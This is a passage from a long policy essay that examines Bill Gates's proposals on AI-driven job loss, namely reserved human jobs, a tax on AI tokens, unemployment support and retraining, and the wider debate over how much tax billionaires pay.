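Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" society might initially reserve 40% of jobs, and that this was "as high as I can get". He told GeekWire that he had worked on the problem with Claude and considered shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to share the remaining work.

The United States has about 160 million jobs, so 40% would be 64 million. Private education and health care, including childcare and home care, employ about 27 million people, and public schools and universities about 11 million. Construction, leisure and hospitality add roughly 25 million. Reserving every job in these industries would just about reach 40%, but it would also protect hospital accountants and hotel booking clerks, whose work has little to do with human contact.

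If machines did all the work not reserved for people and no new jobs appeared, people would have 40% of today's working hours to share. Dividing those hours equally would cut a 40-hour week to 16 hours. At current hourly pay, workers would lose 60% of their wages and would need other income. This is a worst case, since AI is unlikely to take every unreserved job, but a 40% reserve would leave the other 60% of working hours unprotected.

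Anil Gupta, a strategy professor at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, proposes a milder version of the same remedy. In the school's *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), he estimates that a four-day week could absorb the loss of 20% of human work to AI. But if employers paid the same weekly wage for four days, each hour would cost them 25% more, which would give them another reason to automate.

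### Who decides, and who checks

Gates left open who would choose the reserved jobs and how governments would stop companies from cheating. He wrote that these questions "will need to be worked out in public".

Some governments already reserve work for people. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, which keeps petrol station attendants in work. The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can see who is pumping the petrol. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work, which is close to what Gates wants for mental health care.

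The Illinois rule is harder to enforce, because a therapist could ask an AI system what to advise and pass on the answer. A law firm could also keep one paralegal to sign documents that AI had written. Human Reserved would therefore work best where a person has to be physically present and worst in office work, where Gates expects the first job losses.

Foreign competition raises a similar difficulty, because a bank can easily buy customer support from an automated supplier abroad. Childcare and bathroom installation can't be imported this way. To protect its call-centre staff, a country would have to ban or tax imports of automated customer support.

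Choosing which jobs to protect would also be political, because every threatened occupation would have a reason to ask. Doctors and lawyers, who already have licences and strong professional associations, would probably get protection more easily than call-centre workers.

### Combining a ban with a tax

Reports differ on how Human Reserved and the tax would fit together. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* describes his mechanism as a tax rather than a ban. But Weise reports that Gates wants to ban AI from replacing people in some jobs. A low tax could not do that, and a tax high enough to do it would also end many uses of AI that help workers. It would make more sense to ban AI from replacing people in the jobs that society wants to keep, and to put a low tax on AI use elsewhere to raise money.

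Reserving a job for a person also preserves the payroll tax on it, which raises far more than a 3% token tax on the AI that could replace that person would. But in the earlier example of a $40,000 employee and a $4,000 AI agent, keeping the employee would cost the employer, and eventually its customers, about $39,000 more a year. If AI could replace people that cheaply in all 64 million reserved jobs, the extra cost would be about $2.5 trillion a year, or nearly 8% of US output.

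Gates accepts that protecting jobs is inefficient. In a passage that Pringle quoted, he replies that critics overlook the broader value of work and that faster innovation will let society "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

Eight per cent of output is more than a little, but a fast-growing economy could afford to give it up. An economy growing by 4% a year expands by 48% over ten years, while one growing by 2% a year expands by 22%. Even after giving up 8% of its output, the faster economy would be about 12% richer than the slower one. However, reserving so many jobs would probably slow the growth that is supposed to pay for them.

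How much society would lose depends on what the protected workers would otherwise do. If they could find other jobs worth $40,000, keeping them in their current jobs would cost the country that output. If they would otherwise be unemployed, most of the extra $39,000 is a transfer from customers to workers, and little output is lost. Gates's answer is therefore most convincing if he is right that displaced workers won't find other work, but if his critics are right about the job market, the policy would be expensive and largely unnecessary.

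### Huang and Gupta on the job forecast

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the forecast. In the week the essay appeared, he told Fox Business that AI would disrupt many jobs but create more than it destroyed (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). He argued that more productive companies earn more, invest more and hire more people. He also expects data centres and new factories to need many electricians, plumbers and other skilled workers.

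Huang may be right about the companies that adopt AI but wrong about the economy, because those companies can grow by taking customers from others. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers that bought robots increased employment faster than other firms, but their competitors lost so much business that employment in the industry as a whole fell. Lower prices can offset such losses if customers buy much more. Gates acknowledged this in January and still expects it to happen with software.

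Huang objected to the token tax more vaguely, saying there were probably many ways for productive people to contribute. He agreed with Gates about raising taxes on the very rich, which he said he was "perfectly fine" with. A token tax would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, so Huang has an interest in opposing it, but that doesn't make his point about hiring wrong.

Gupta reported that US employers posted 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, against 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019. Advertisements aimed at recent graduates rose from 11.7% of all postings in late 2022 to 12.6% in late 2025. He argued that this share should have fallen if AI were eliminating entry-level jobs.

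His figures conflict with the Stanford payroll study less than they seem to. They count job postings rather than hires, and they cover all occupations, including those where AI can do little and young people's employment has grown. Firms could advertise more jobs for graduates overall while hiring fewer young programmers and bookkeepers. But the figures are evidence against any suggestion that entry-level work was already disappearing across the economy.

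### Bryson's critique

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, responded to the essay point by point on her blog the next day, in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (Bryson, 2026). She agreed with Gates about crime, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the risks to children. She rejected his claim that this transition is different from earlier ones, citing a European Central Bank researcher who had so far found no evidence that generative AI marks a break with the internet. That is a reasonable objection to his certainty, but if Gates is right that most of the disruption is still to come, there would be no evidence of it yet.

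Bryson also objected that financial policy, not technology, caused the Great Depression. This misses Gates's point, because Gates used the Depression to show how far unemployment can rise and how it came back down, and did not blame technology for it.

Her criticism of Human Reserved is more serious. Carers for the elderly, she wrote, are "literally breaking their backs" in a part of the economy that can't grow the way software does. Reserving such jobs without improving them could create an underclass permanently stuck in bad work. She would give these workers better pay and technology, and would instead reserve for people the responsibility for what every organisation does. Gates's hybrid jobs meet part of this objection, since a carer could use a lifting machine and still provide the care. But he says little about pay, and a ban on automation does not raise it by itself.

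Bryson argued that robots are "uncountable" and that governments should tax the people who make money from them. This approach would avoid having to define a robot or a token, but it would do less to discourage a firm from replacing an employee.

She also suspected Gates of focusing on generative AI to shield other, more profitable kinds of AI from regulation, and thought his confidence that AI's errors would soon disappear suited companies that want high valuations. His ties to the industry give the second suspicion some basis, but his token tax would work against those valuations.

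### The Trump administration

Before the essay appeared, the US administration had taken a more relaxed view of AI's effect on jobs. President Trump said on 4 May that AI would probably kill jobs but also "create a lot of jobs", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026). The director of the National Economic Council, which advises the president, saw no sign in the data that anybody was losing a job to AI, TechRadar reported. That claim was defensible if it referred to dismissals, but it left out the young people whom firms had not hired.

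In September Trump went further and called claims that AI could seriously harm people a "hoax". In CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026), Gates said Trump was "in the place that everybody else is in", meaning that most people at first assume AI is like earlier technologies. He did not accuse Trump of bad faith. Trump's remark dismissed the danger without addressing Gates's reasons for thinking AI is different.

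The two sides also disagree about regulation. In June Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but does not let the government turn the testing into a licensing requirement. Gates wants mandatory checks on the most dangerous models. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his ideas to the administration, he replied that the interviewer could tell him "who at the White House I should be talking to".

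### Support, and doubts about the messenger

Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base, but thought two of Gates's three proposals would fail. CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026) included a video of an MIT professor echoing his warning that society is not prepared.

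Among AI company leaders, Amodei of Anthropic gave the clearest public support for a similar tax, having suggested one more than a year earlier. Gates says nearly all the industry leaders he knows are worried too, but that doesn't mean they support a token tax, and nobody else can check what they told him in private. Weise reports that the tax has also gained some support on Wall Street.

Unions have pursued something like Human Reserved through bargaining. In 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars port equipment from operating without human involvement. The contract is a precedent for Gates's idea, not an endorsement of it. It suggests that workers with enough bargaining power can reserve their jobs themselves, while call-centre staff, who have much less, would need a law.

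Other doubts were about Gates himself. He conceded to Weise that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. A US court found in 2000 that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. His past contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had drawn new attention in 2026, and he pulled out of an AI conference that February. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing in the matter. He answered questions from a House committee for nearly six hours in June.

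Hannah Wong, a former communications director at OpenAI, doubted that long public statements by technology leaders persuade anyone. The National quoted her as saying they "can fall flat" when executives promise opportunities for all after laying off thousands. Gates made no such promise, and he no longer runs a company that could lay people off.

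## What the money would buy: income support and retraining

Gates wants the revenue from taxing AI to support people who lose their jobs and to retrain them. US unemployment benefits protect recipients, but usually for six months at most, and only about a quarter of unemployed people receive them. Retraining has a mixed record. A few small programmes have raised pay by a third or more, but the most recent national experiment found no measurable gain from offering to pay for courses.

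Gates returned to the subject on 4 December 2026, in an open letter to the Congress that meets in January. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) reports that he asked for federal money to track job losses caused by AI, retrain displaced workers and set up large support programmes. He cited as precedents the public jobs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill's funding of veterans' education after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars the federal government spent during the pandemic.

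### How unemployment insurance works now

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules, and employers pay for nearly all of it through a tax on wages. To qualify, a person must have earned enough recently and be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). People who resign usually don't qualify.

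Unemployment benefits typically replace about half of previous pay, up to a weekly maximum that the National Employment Law Project puts at $235 in Mississippi and $1,152 in Washington state. Someone who earned $40,000 a year, or $769 a week, would get about $385 a week in Washington but only $235 in Mississippi. The average benefit nationally was $492 a week in the year to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

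Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Arkansas and Florida stop after 12 and Georgia after 14, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Alabama also stops after 14 but adds five weeks for people in approved training. Extended benefits can add another 13 or 20 weeks, depending on economic conditions in the state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Congress designed extended benefits for recessions, and AI could eliminate many office jobs without pushing any state's unemployment rate high enough to trigger them.

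In the year to July 2026, 36% of recipients used up their benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by duration of unemployment* shows that in the second quarter of 2025, about 1.6 million people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, longer than nearly every state pays benefits.

The economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found from bank records that households cut their spending by about 12% in the month when unemployment benefits ran out, although they had known the date for months. Longer benefits would prevent some of that hardship, but they tend to keep people unemployed somewhat longer, because some search less hard or turn down early offers. That drawback is smaller if AI has removed the jobs they would have looked for.

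### People who never got a first job

In mid-July 2026, roughly 7 million people were unemployed and about 1.9 million were claiming state unemployment benefits. The others had used up their benefits, quit their jobs, been self-employed, never applied, or earned too little to qualify.

The earnings test excludes the group that AI has probably hurt most so far. A graduate looking for a first job has no earnings to count, and so gets nothing, however long the search takes. In July 2025, 985,000 unemployed Americans, about one in seven, had never had a job. AI was not the reason for most of this unemployment, since new school-leavers and graduates start looking for work every year.

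Congress made an exception to the rule during the pandemic, when it created a temporary benefit for self-employed people and for some people whose first job had fallen through because of Covid. A government could use token tax revenue to fund a similar benefit, but it couldn't tell which young people AI had kept out of work, so it would have to pay all of them. Even $200 a week for 985,000 people would cost about $10 billion a year.

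### Two national experiments and a study of trade victims

The first big US test of job training began in 1987. Researchers randomly chose which of about 20,000 applicants in 16 areas could enrol in a federal programme and which would be turned away for 18 months. Over the next two and a half years, women who enrolled earned about 15% more than they otherwise would have, and men about 8% more. Young people who had left school saw no measurable gain in earnings.

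The second experiment, which began in 2011, covered about 36,000 people in 28 areas. One group got only basic services such as job listings. Another could also see an adviser, and a third could get both an adviser and money for training. After 30 months, the advisers had raised earnings, but the offer of training money had produced no detectable further gain. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites ten-year evaluations that also found no improvement from retraining.

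Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a more hopeful result when he studied Trade Adjustment Assistance. The programme offered free retraining, and income support that lasted well beyond ordinary unemployment benefits, to people who had lost their jobs to imports. Federal investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved applications more readily than others. Cases reached investigators more or less by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose cases had gone to stricter or more lenient investigators.

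Using records of about 300,000 workers, he found that those in approved groups earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. They earned less at first, while training. The yearly gain then grew before fading to nothing by the tenth year. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

### Training for a particular industry

The largest gains come from sector-based programmes, which train low-wage workers for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, often in health care, computing or manufacturing. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes. Participants' earnings rose by just over 10% to more than a third, mostly because they moved into better-paid work rather than because more of them had jobs.

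One of the four, Year Up, is especially relevant here because it takes 18-to-24-year-olds. It gives them about six months of classes and then a six-month placement with a company. Participants went on to earn over $7,000 a year more than applicants the trial randomly excluded, and the gain lasted at least five years. The programme cost about $28,000 a person, and employers paid more than half of that.

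So money can help young people who are struggling to start a career, though Year Up's record predates ChatGPT. Many of its placements were in computer support, finance and customer service, where firms now need fewer junior workers.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

The evidence on people in jobs that AI can do is newer and comes from comparisons rather than experiments. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched the trainee in each of 108,215 periods of federally funded training from 2012 to 2023 with a similar person who got only help with job searching. Many of the trainees from the most exposed jobs had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

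After training, trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched comparison workers, or roughly 14%. Those who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained less, about $1,040. So the usual advice to learn AI skills seems worse than advice to learn something else, at least for this fairly low-paid group.

The main doubt is that caseworkers decide who gets to train, and they may choose the people most likely to do well anyway. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter studied, though Hyman and colleagues got nearly the same result when they relaxed that rule. They followed people for just nine months after training, too short a time to see whether the gain fades as the gain from Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

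A revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* extends the data to 2024 and estimates the gain for exposed workers at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

Jacobs and Canedy reached a more pessimistic conclusion after examining 23 million records from the same federal system. They found that 45% of participants went back to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation. They also scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to changes in pay and a move away from routine tasks. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. That score probably overstates the benefit, because they had to leave out people who finished without finding work.

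The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Only about 5% of the people in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, so their averages mostly describe help with job searching, while Hyman and colleagues studied the few who trained. Leaving routine work also doesn't always protect people from AI. A cashier who becomes a paralegal would score well on Jacobs and Canedy's scale but would be in one of the occupations Gates expects to disappear first.

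### Why the results differ so much

Part of the disagreement is about what the researchers measured. The experiment that began in 2011 tested an *offer* of training money, and many people without the offer found courses some other way. Suppose training raises pay by $4,000 a year, but the offer brings only 10 more people in every 100 into a course. The average difference between the groups is then $400, which is hard to detect when earnings vary by tens of thousands of dollars. The experiment is good evidence that more vouchers of the same kind would achieve little, but weaker evidence that the courses are useless.

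The sector-based programmes also screen applicants, turn many away and build courses around vacancies that employers have described, while the federal system mostly gives people a voucher and a list of more than 75,000 programmes, without comparable data on how past students fared. Jacobs and Canedo found the best outcomes in employer-led programmes, above all apprenticeships, which made up just 2% of federally funded training in 2023–24. But the good programmes would be difficult to expand, because any that succeed partly by choosing their students would get worse results if they took everyone.

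Economists disagree about how the state of the job market affects retraining. David Card and co-authors reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found signs that such programmes work better when unemployment is high. Hyman and colleagues found the opposite. The gains they measured came mostly from the years when employers were shortest of staff, perhaps because firms then took certificates seriously from people they would normally have overlooked. If Hyman and colleagues are right, retraining would work worst in the slump that Gates fears.

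In a French experiment that points the same way, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young, educated job seekers who got intensive help in each of 235 local areas. Some of the gains came at the expense of other job seekers in the same area, particularly where jobs were scarce. Ordinary trials don't detect this because they measure whether trainees find work, but not whether other people miss out on those jobs as a result.

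### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to people aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. It covered half the drop in pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

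Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by roughly 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years, and added about $18,000 to total earnings over four years. They calculated that the scheme paid for itself, because people claimed less in benefits and paid more in tax. In a Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s, offering displaced workers 75% of their lost pay raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points.

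Wage insurance is cheap even if the Canadian result is more accurate. At $5,000 per person per year, $3 billion would cover 600,000 people for a year. Etzioni favored this kind of top-up in his reply to Gates, and his preference therefore looks sound for experienced workers, but wage insurance doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

### What $3 billion would cover

A 3% token tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. That would be enough to give about 88,000 displaced workers $24,000 each to live on for a year and $10,000 each for training.

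Current figures change the sum only a little. The average unemployment benefit comes to about $25,600 over 52 weeks. Jacobs and Canedy report that the federal system spends $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers, or $2,500 each. That is much less than $10,000, but the vouchers pay for the kind of training with the poorest record.

| One year's package | Cost per person | People covered by $3 billion | Cost for a million people |
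|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 of support, $10,000 of training | $34,000 | 88,000 | $34 billion |
| Average benefit, $10,000 of training | $35,600 | 84,000 | $35.6 billion |
| Average benefit, federal voucher | $28,100 | 107,000 | $28.1 billion |
| Average benefit for the second half of the year only, $10,000 of training | $22,800 | 132,000 | $22.8 billion |

The last row assumes that existing unemployment insurance pays for the first 26 weeks. Even then, $3 billion would reach about 2% of the people now unemployed.

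The regular unemployment insurance system paid out $34.4 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. That sum would give a million people the first package in the table. The regular system reached 5.3 million people with it because most drew benefits for a few months and the system didn't pay for courses.

A low token tax could pay for a serious trial of better training or for national wage insurance, but not for income support in the emergency Gates describes. If unemployment reached 25%, as it did in 1933, about 42 million Americans would be out of work, and paying them the average unemployment benefit would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. The government would need broader taxes to cover that, and Fortune notes that Gates expects income tax receipts to be falling at the same time.

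### If AI can do the new jobs too

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates wrote that AI will soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks". If so, it may also be better at whatever displaced workers retrain to do. Jacobs and Canedy argue more modestly that there may not be enough secure, well-paid work to retrain into, and they doubt that any training programme could overcome that.

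In August, though, Gates wrote that the new jobs would mostly need skills that take many years to learn. That is a different problem, and money can help with it. Two years of support at the average benefit plus $20,000 of training would cost about $71,000 per person, so $3 billion would cover about 42,000 people. Retraining would stop making sense only if AI learned the new work faster than people could.

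Most workers in jobs exposed to AI seem fairly well placed to change jobs, provided other jobs are available. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations on worker characteristics that make this easier, such as savings and transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, many of them clerical workers, are in exposed occupations with little capacity to adapt.

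The usual reply to Gates is that the wealth AI creates will increase demand for other work. Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist who has written a book on the subject, told Fortune (2026) that she agrees with economists who think this could offset job losses. This can happen even if people are no better than machines at the work, as long as customers prefer a person.

A household that spends $60,000 a year might spend $6,000 of it on services such as childcare, haircuts and live music. If AI halved the price of everything else, the household would save $27,000. If it spent a fifth of that on those services, its spending on them would nearly double, to $11,400. But this works only if the household still has its $60,000 and the gains don't go mainly to a few shareholders who save them.

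I find the reply plausible about the number of jobs but much less plausible about their pay. Much of this work is already poorly paid. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants in federal programmes end up in low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant. Displaced office workers would add to the supply of applicants.

Governments could also create the demand themselves by spending the revenue on care for the elderly and help for children, as Gates proposed doing with robot tax revenue in 2017. A full-time job at $15 an hour, about what US childcare workers earn, costs roughly $33,600 a year including the employer's payroll tax. That is almost the same as a year of support and training, and it also provides care. But the cost recurs every year, and not everyone would want the work. Gates wrote in August that nobody can tell a 55-year-old who has spent a career in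 construction to go and work in an elder care facility "and expect them to find it fulfilling".

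## How billionaires are taxed and what Gates would change

Gates has said since at least 2018 that people as rich as he is should pay more tax, and the evidence largely supports him. Research has found that the richest 400 or so Americans pay a smaller share of their income in tax than the country's highest earners do, and a leading critic's own figures show the same. Gates mainly favours higher taxes on investment gains and inheritances. These would raise money but miss most of the growth in a founder's unsold shares, where much of the wealth from AI is now building up.

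### What he has said since 2018

In February 2018 Gates told CNN that he had paid more than $10 billion in tax, more than anyone else, and that the government should require people like him to pay "significantly higher taxes". He also criticised the 2017 tax law for benefiting the rich much more than the middle class, according to The Washington Times (2018). Gates may no longer be the person who has paid the most, because Elon Musk said he would owe more than $11 billion for 2021 alone.

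A year later Gates was more specific. Business Insider reported that he wanted to tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, more like ordinary income. He also wanted a 55% estate tax on whatever people leave above $3.5 million when they die. But he thought some politicians' plans were so extreme that the rich would hide income and move it offshore, as Patel reported in *Bill Gates says tax policies like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez’s are ‘missing the picture’*.

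Elizabeth Warren's plan bothered Gates most. By November 2019 Warren, then running for president, was proposing a yearly tax of 2% on wealth above $50 million and 6% above $1 billion. Gates told a New York Times conference that paying $20 billion would be fine, but that at $100 billion he would start doing some maths about what he had left. He added that he was joking, and Warren replied that he would not owe $100 billion.

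Both were partly right. Warren's tax would have taken roughly $6.4 billion of Gates's fortune of about $107 billion in the first year. If his investments had earned 6% a year, his fortune would have stayed about the same size, and his payments would have totaled $100 billion after 16 years.

In a blog post at the end of 2019, Gates again backed higher taxes on capital gains and estates, and also suggested taxing large fortunes held for ten years or more. *Bill Gates says we should tax the rich* (Bove, 2023) reports that in 2023 he was surprised taxes had not risen further, though he would not ban billionaires.

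In September 2024, Gates told the journalist Kara Swisher that he "would take away 62%" of his own wealth, while Senator Bernie Sanders would take more than 99%. Pringle (2024), in *Bill Gates is open to losing $101 billion to the tax man*, applied the 62% to a fortune of $163 billion, which comes to $101 billion. According to Moneywise's *'Wild that we do have billionaires'*, Gates meant that he would have about 38% of his actual wealth if his preferred tax system had existed throughout his life. So he was describing the effect of decades of higher taxes, not offering to pay $101 billion at once.

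Gates made his most recent and broadest statement in November 2026, when he told the Financial Times that a world with AI will need changes to tax systems, "including the ability to tax people with huge wealth", as Pringle reported. That could mean a wealth tax like the one he resisted in 2019, but he did not give a rate or say what the tax would apply to.

### Do $40 billion and 62% agree?

Gates says he has paid $14 billion in tax, $26 billion less than the $40 billion he mentioned to The Observer. That difference is roughly a quarter of the $100 billion or so he pledged to his foundation in 2025. His 62% figure implies a much larger loss of $67 billion to $101 billion, based on estimates that put his fortune at $108 billion to $163 billion around the time of the Swisher interview and soon afterwards.

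The two statements can both still be right, because if Gates had paid more tax long ago, he would also have lost the growth on that money. At 7% a year, $26 billion becomes about $72 billion in 15 years and $101 billion in 20. If the extra tax had been due 15 to 20 years ago on average, and he would otherwise have kept the money invested, he would now be poorer by about the amount he told Swisher. Gates has not published a calculation, so this is only one way to reconcile the statements.

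Taxing Gates's capital gains as ordinary income would probably not have raised his total taxes to $40 billion. Since the early 1990s, the top federal rate on ordinary income has been between 1.4 and 2.3 times the top rate on long-term gains. Even if all of the $14 billion he paid had been tax on gains, the higher rates would have raised it to between $20 billion and $33 billion. The rest would have to come from a tax on shares he did not sell, state taxes, or an eventual estate tax.

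Gates's tax returns are private, but leaked records allow a partial check of the $14 billion. GOBankingRates' *Bill Gates Notoriously Calls for Higher Taxes on the Rich* cites a federal income tax rate of 18.4% for Gates, from records obtained by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica put his average reported income at $2.85 billion a year for 2013 to 2018, so his tax was about $520 million a year. At that rate, he would have paid about $4 billion between early 2019 and October 2026, which matches the increase he describes. The first $10 billion is harder to check because most of it dates from before 2013.

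### How a $10 billion gain escapes income tax

The founder in the earlier example has an untaxed gain of $10 billion on $100 billion of shares, but still needs money to live on.

Suppose the founder wants $200 million to spend. The founder could sell about $262 million of shares that cost almost nothing and pay $62 million in federal tax. The founder could instead borrow $200 million against the shares. A loan isn't income, so the founder would owe no tax on it and would pay perhaps $10 million a year in interest. If the shares grow by 7% a year, the unsold $262 million would gain $18 million in the first year, which more than covers the interest.

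Moneywise reports that law professors at Yale and Michigan cited Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, as someone who borrows this way. But such borrowing probably matters less than its fame suggests. Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow, law professors at those universities, found that new borrowing came to only 1% or 2% of the economic income of the richest 1% of Americans. Most rich people have enough cash from dividends, salaries and occasional sales to cover their spending, and they keep the rest of their shares.

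When the founder dies, the tax law treats the shares as if they had cost their market value on that day. The founder's children can sell them immediately, repay any loan and owe no income tax on the $10 billion. The main tax that can still apply is the estate tax, which takes 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million, but nothing from what goes to a spouse or a charity.

The table shows several outcomes for the $10 billion gain. It leaves out state taxes and the $15 million allowance, which is too small to matter here.

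| What the founder does with the $10 billion | Federal tax |
|---|---|
| Sells the shares and leaves the proceeds to children, with no tax planning | $5.43 billion |
| Keeps the shares and leaves them to children, with no tax planning | $4 billion |
| Sells the shares and gives the proceeds to a spouse | $2.38 billion |
| Keeps the shares until death and pays estate tax at the average rate for the richest unmarried Americans | $0.68 billion |
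| Keeps the shares and leaves them to a spouse | Nothing until the spouse dies |
| Gives the shares to a charitable foundation | Nothing |

The first two rows show that the reset at death saves the family about $1.4 billion even if the estate tax works perfectly. In practice, the estate tax collects far less than 40% of a fortune. In administrative data for 2010 to 2020, the estates of unmarried people among the richest 400 were declared at only 39% of the value Forbes magazine had estimated. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed more than half of that, and the tax took 39% of the remainder. Overall, the tax collected about 7% of the Forbes estimate.

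Legal planning probably explains much of the low valuation. A family can put its shares in a partnership and argue that each minority stake is worth less than its share of the whole, because the owner can't control the business or easily sell the stake. A founder can also put shares in a trust that pays back their starting value plus modest interest. If the shares gain more than the interest, the children receive the excess free of estate tax.

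A founder who gives shares to a foundation avoids tax on the gain and can usually also deduct the shares' full market value from other income, up to a yearly limit. This applies to Gates, who said in 2019 that his fortune would go to his foundation, except for taxes, his own spending and some money for his children, according to The Washington Times.

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, for example, paid $973 million in tax from 2014 to 2018 while his wealth grew by $99 billion, according to a ProPublica finding cited by Common Dreams. The tax was under 1% of the increase in his wealth but about 23% of the $4.2 billion of income he reported, close to the top rate on capital gains.

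### What the richest 400 pay

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* by Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025). They matched 98% of the people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans between 2010 and 2020 to individual, business, estate and gift tax returns.

They counted each person's share of company profits as income, whether or not the companies paid those profits out. A founder who owned 10% of a company that earned $20 billion therefore had $2 billion of income from it, even if it paid no dividend. They then added up all the taxes these people and their companies paid, including state, local and foreign taxes, and treated the companies' taxes as the owners' own.

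On this basis, the richest 400 or so paid 23.8% of their income in tax in 2018–2020. The whole population paid 30.2%, and people with the highest wages and salaries paid about 45%. The richest 100 paid a lower rate (22%) than the next 300 (26.6%).

Individual income tax took only about 11% of the 400's income. Corporate taxes took about 9%, and business property taxes made up most of the rest of the tax they paid. The individual figure is low partly because the listed companies the 400 owned paid out just 19% of their pre-tax profits in dividends, and privately held corporations paid out about 7%.

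Many of the 400 also own partnerships and similar firms, which pay no corporate tax and pass their profits to the owners' tax returns. Together these firms reported losses to the tax authority but profits in their own accounts. The main reason is immediate expensing, the write-off that Gates criticises for favouring robots. Suppose one of these firms earns $100 million and buys $150 million of equipment. If it can deduct the whole purchase at once, its owner reports a $50 million loss. An owner who is active in the business can often deduct that loss from dividends or a salary from elsewhere.

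The effective tax rate of the 400 fell from about 30% in 2010–2017 to 24% in 2018–2020, after the tax law that Gates had called regressive. Part of the fall comes from expensing, which only postpones tax, though a firm that keeps growing can keep postponing it.

Other definitions give very different rates. The White House's *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate* (2021) found that the 400 richest families paid 8.2% from 2010 to 2018, counting only federal individual income tax and including unrealised gains as income. When Balkir and colleagues compared all taxes with the sum of people's spending, taxes and growth in wealth over 2010–2019, the top 400 paid 21.2% and the whole population 21.5%. By that measure the two rates are nearly equal, so the claim that billionaires pay a lower rate than the average American no longer holds.

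### The argument over 24%

David Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, thinks the correct tax rate for the 400 is 38%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with him and lists three corrections.

Splinter's largest adjustment adds 8 percentage points to the estimated tax rate. Forbes often credits one person with money that belongs to siblings or children, who file their own tax returns. Dividing one person's income tax by the profits of a whole family's holdings makes the rate too low. Splinter adds 3 points by removing some gains in share prices that he thinks Balkir and colleagues counted twice. He adds another 3 points for state and local taxes that have been missing from federal data since the 2017 law limited how much of them people could deduct.

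Splinter also lowers the estimated tax rate for the whole population from 30% to 25%, mainly by counting benefits such as Social Security as income. This greatly changes how billionaires compare with ordinary people, but not how they compare with other rich people.

| Group | Balkir and colleagues | Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 400 or so | 24% | 38% |
| Whole population | 30% | 25% |
| Highest earners | 45% | 45% |

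In both columns, the richest people pay a lower rate than the highest earners, though the two rows of top earners aren't identical groups. Balkir and colleagues mean people with very high pay, while Splinter means the top 0.01% by income. In his own summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter acknowledges "a modest decline" at the very top and calls it unsurprising, because the system taxes income, not wealth.

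The Tax Foundation's more fundamental objection is that profits become a shareholder's taxable income only when the company distributes them or the shareholder sells. The law does work this way, but that is a less convincing objection to the measurement, which is meant to show how much income the law leaves out. A company that keeps $2 billion of profit usually becomes more valuable, which makes its owner richer.

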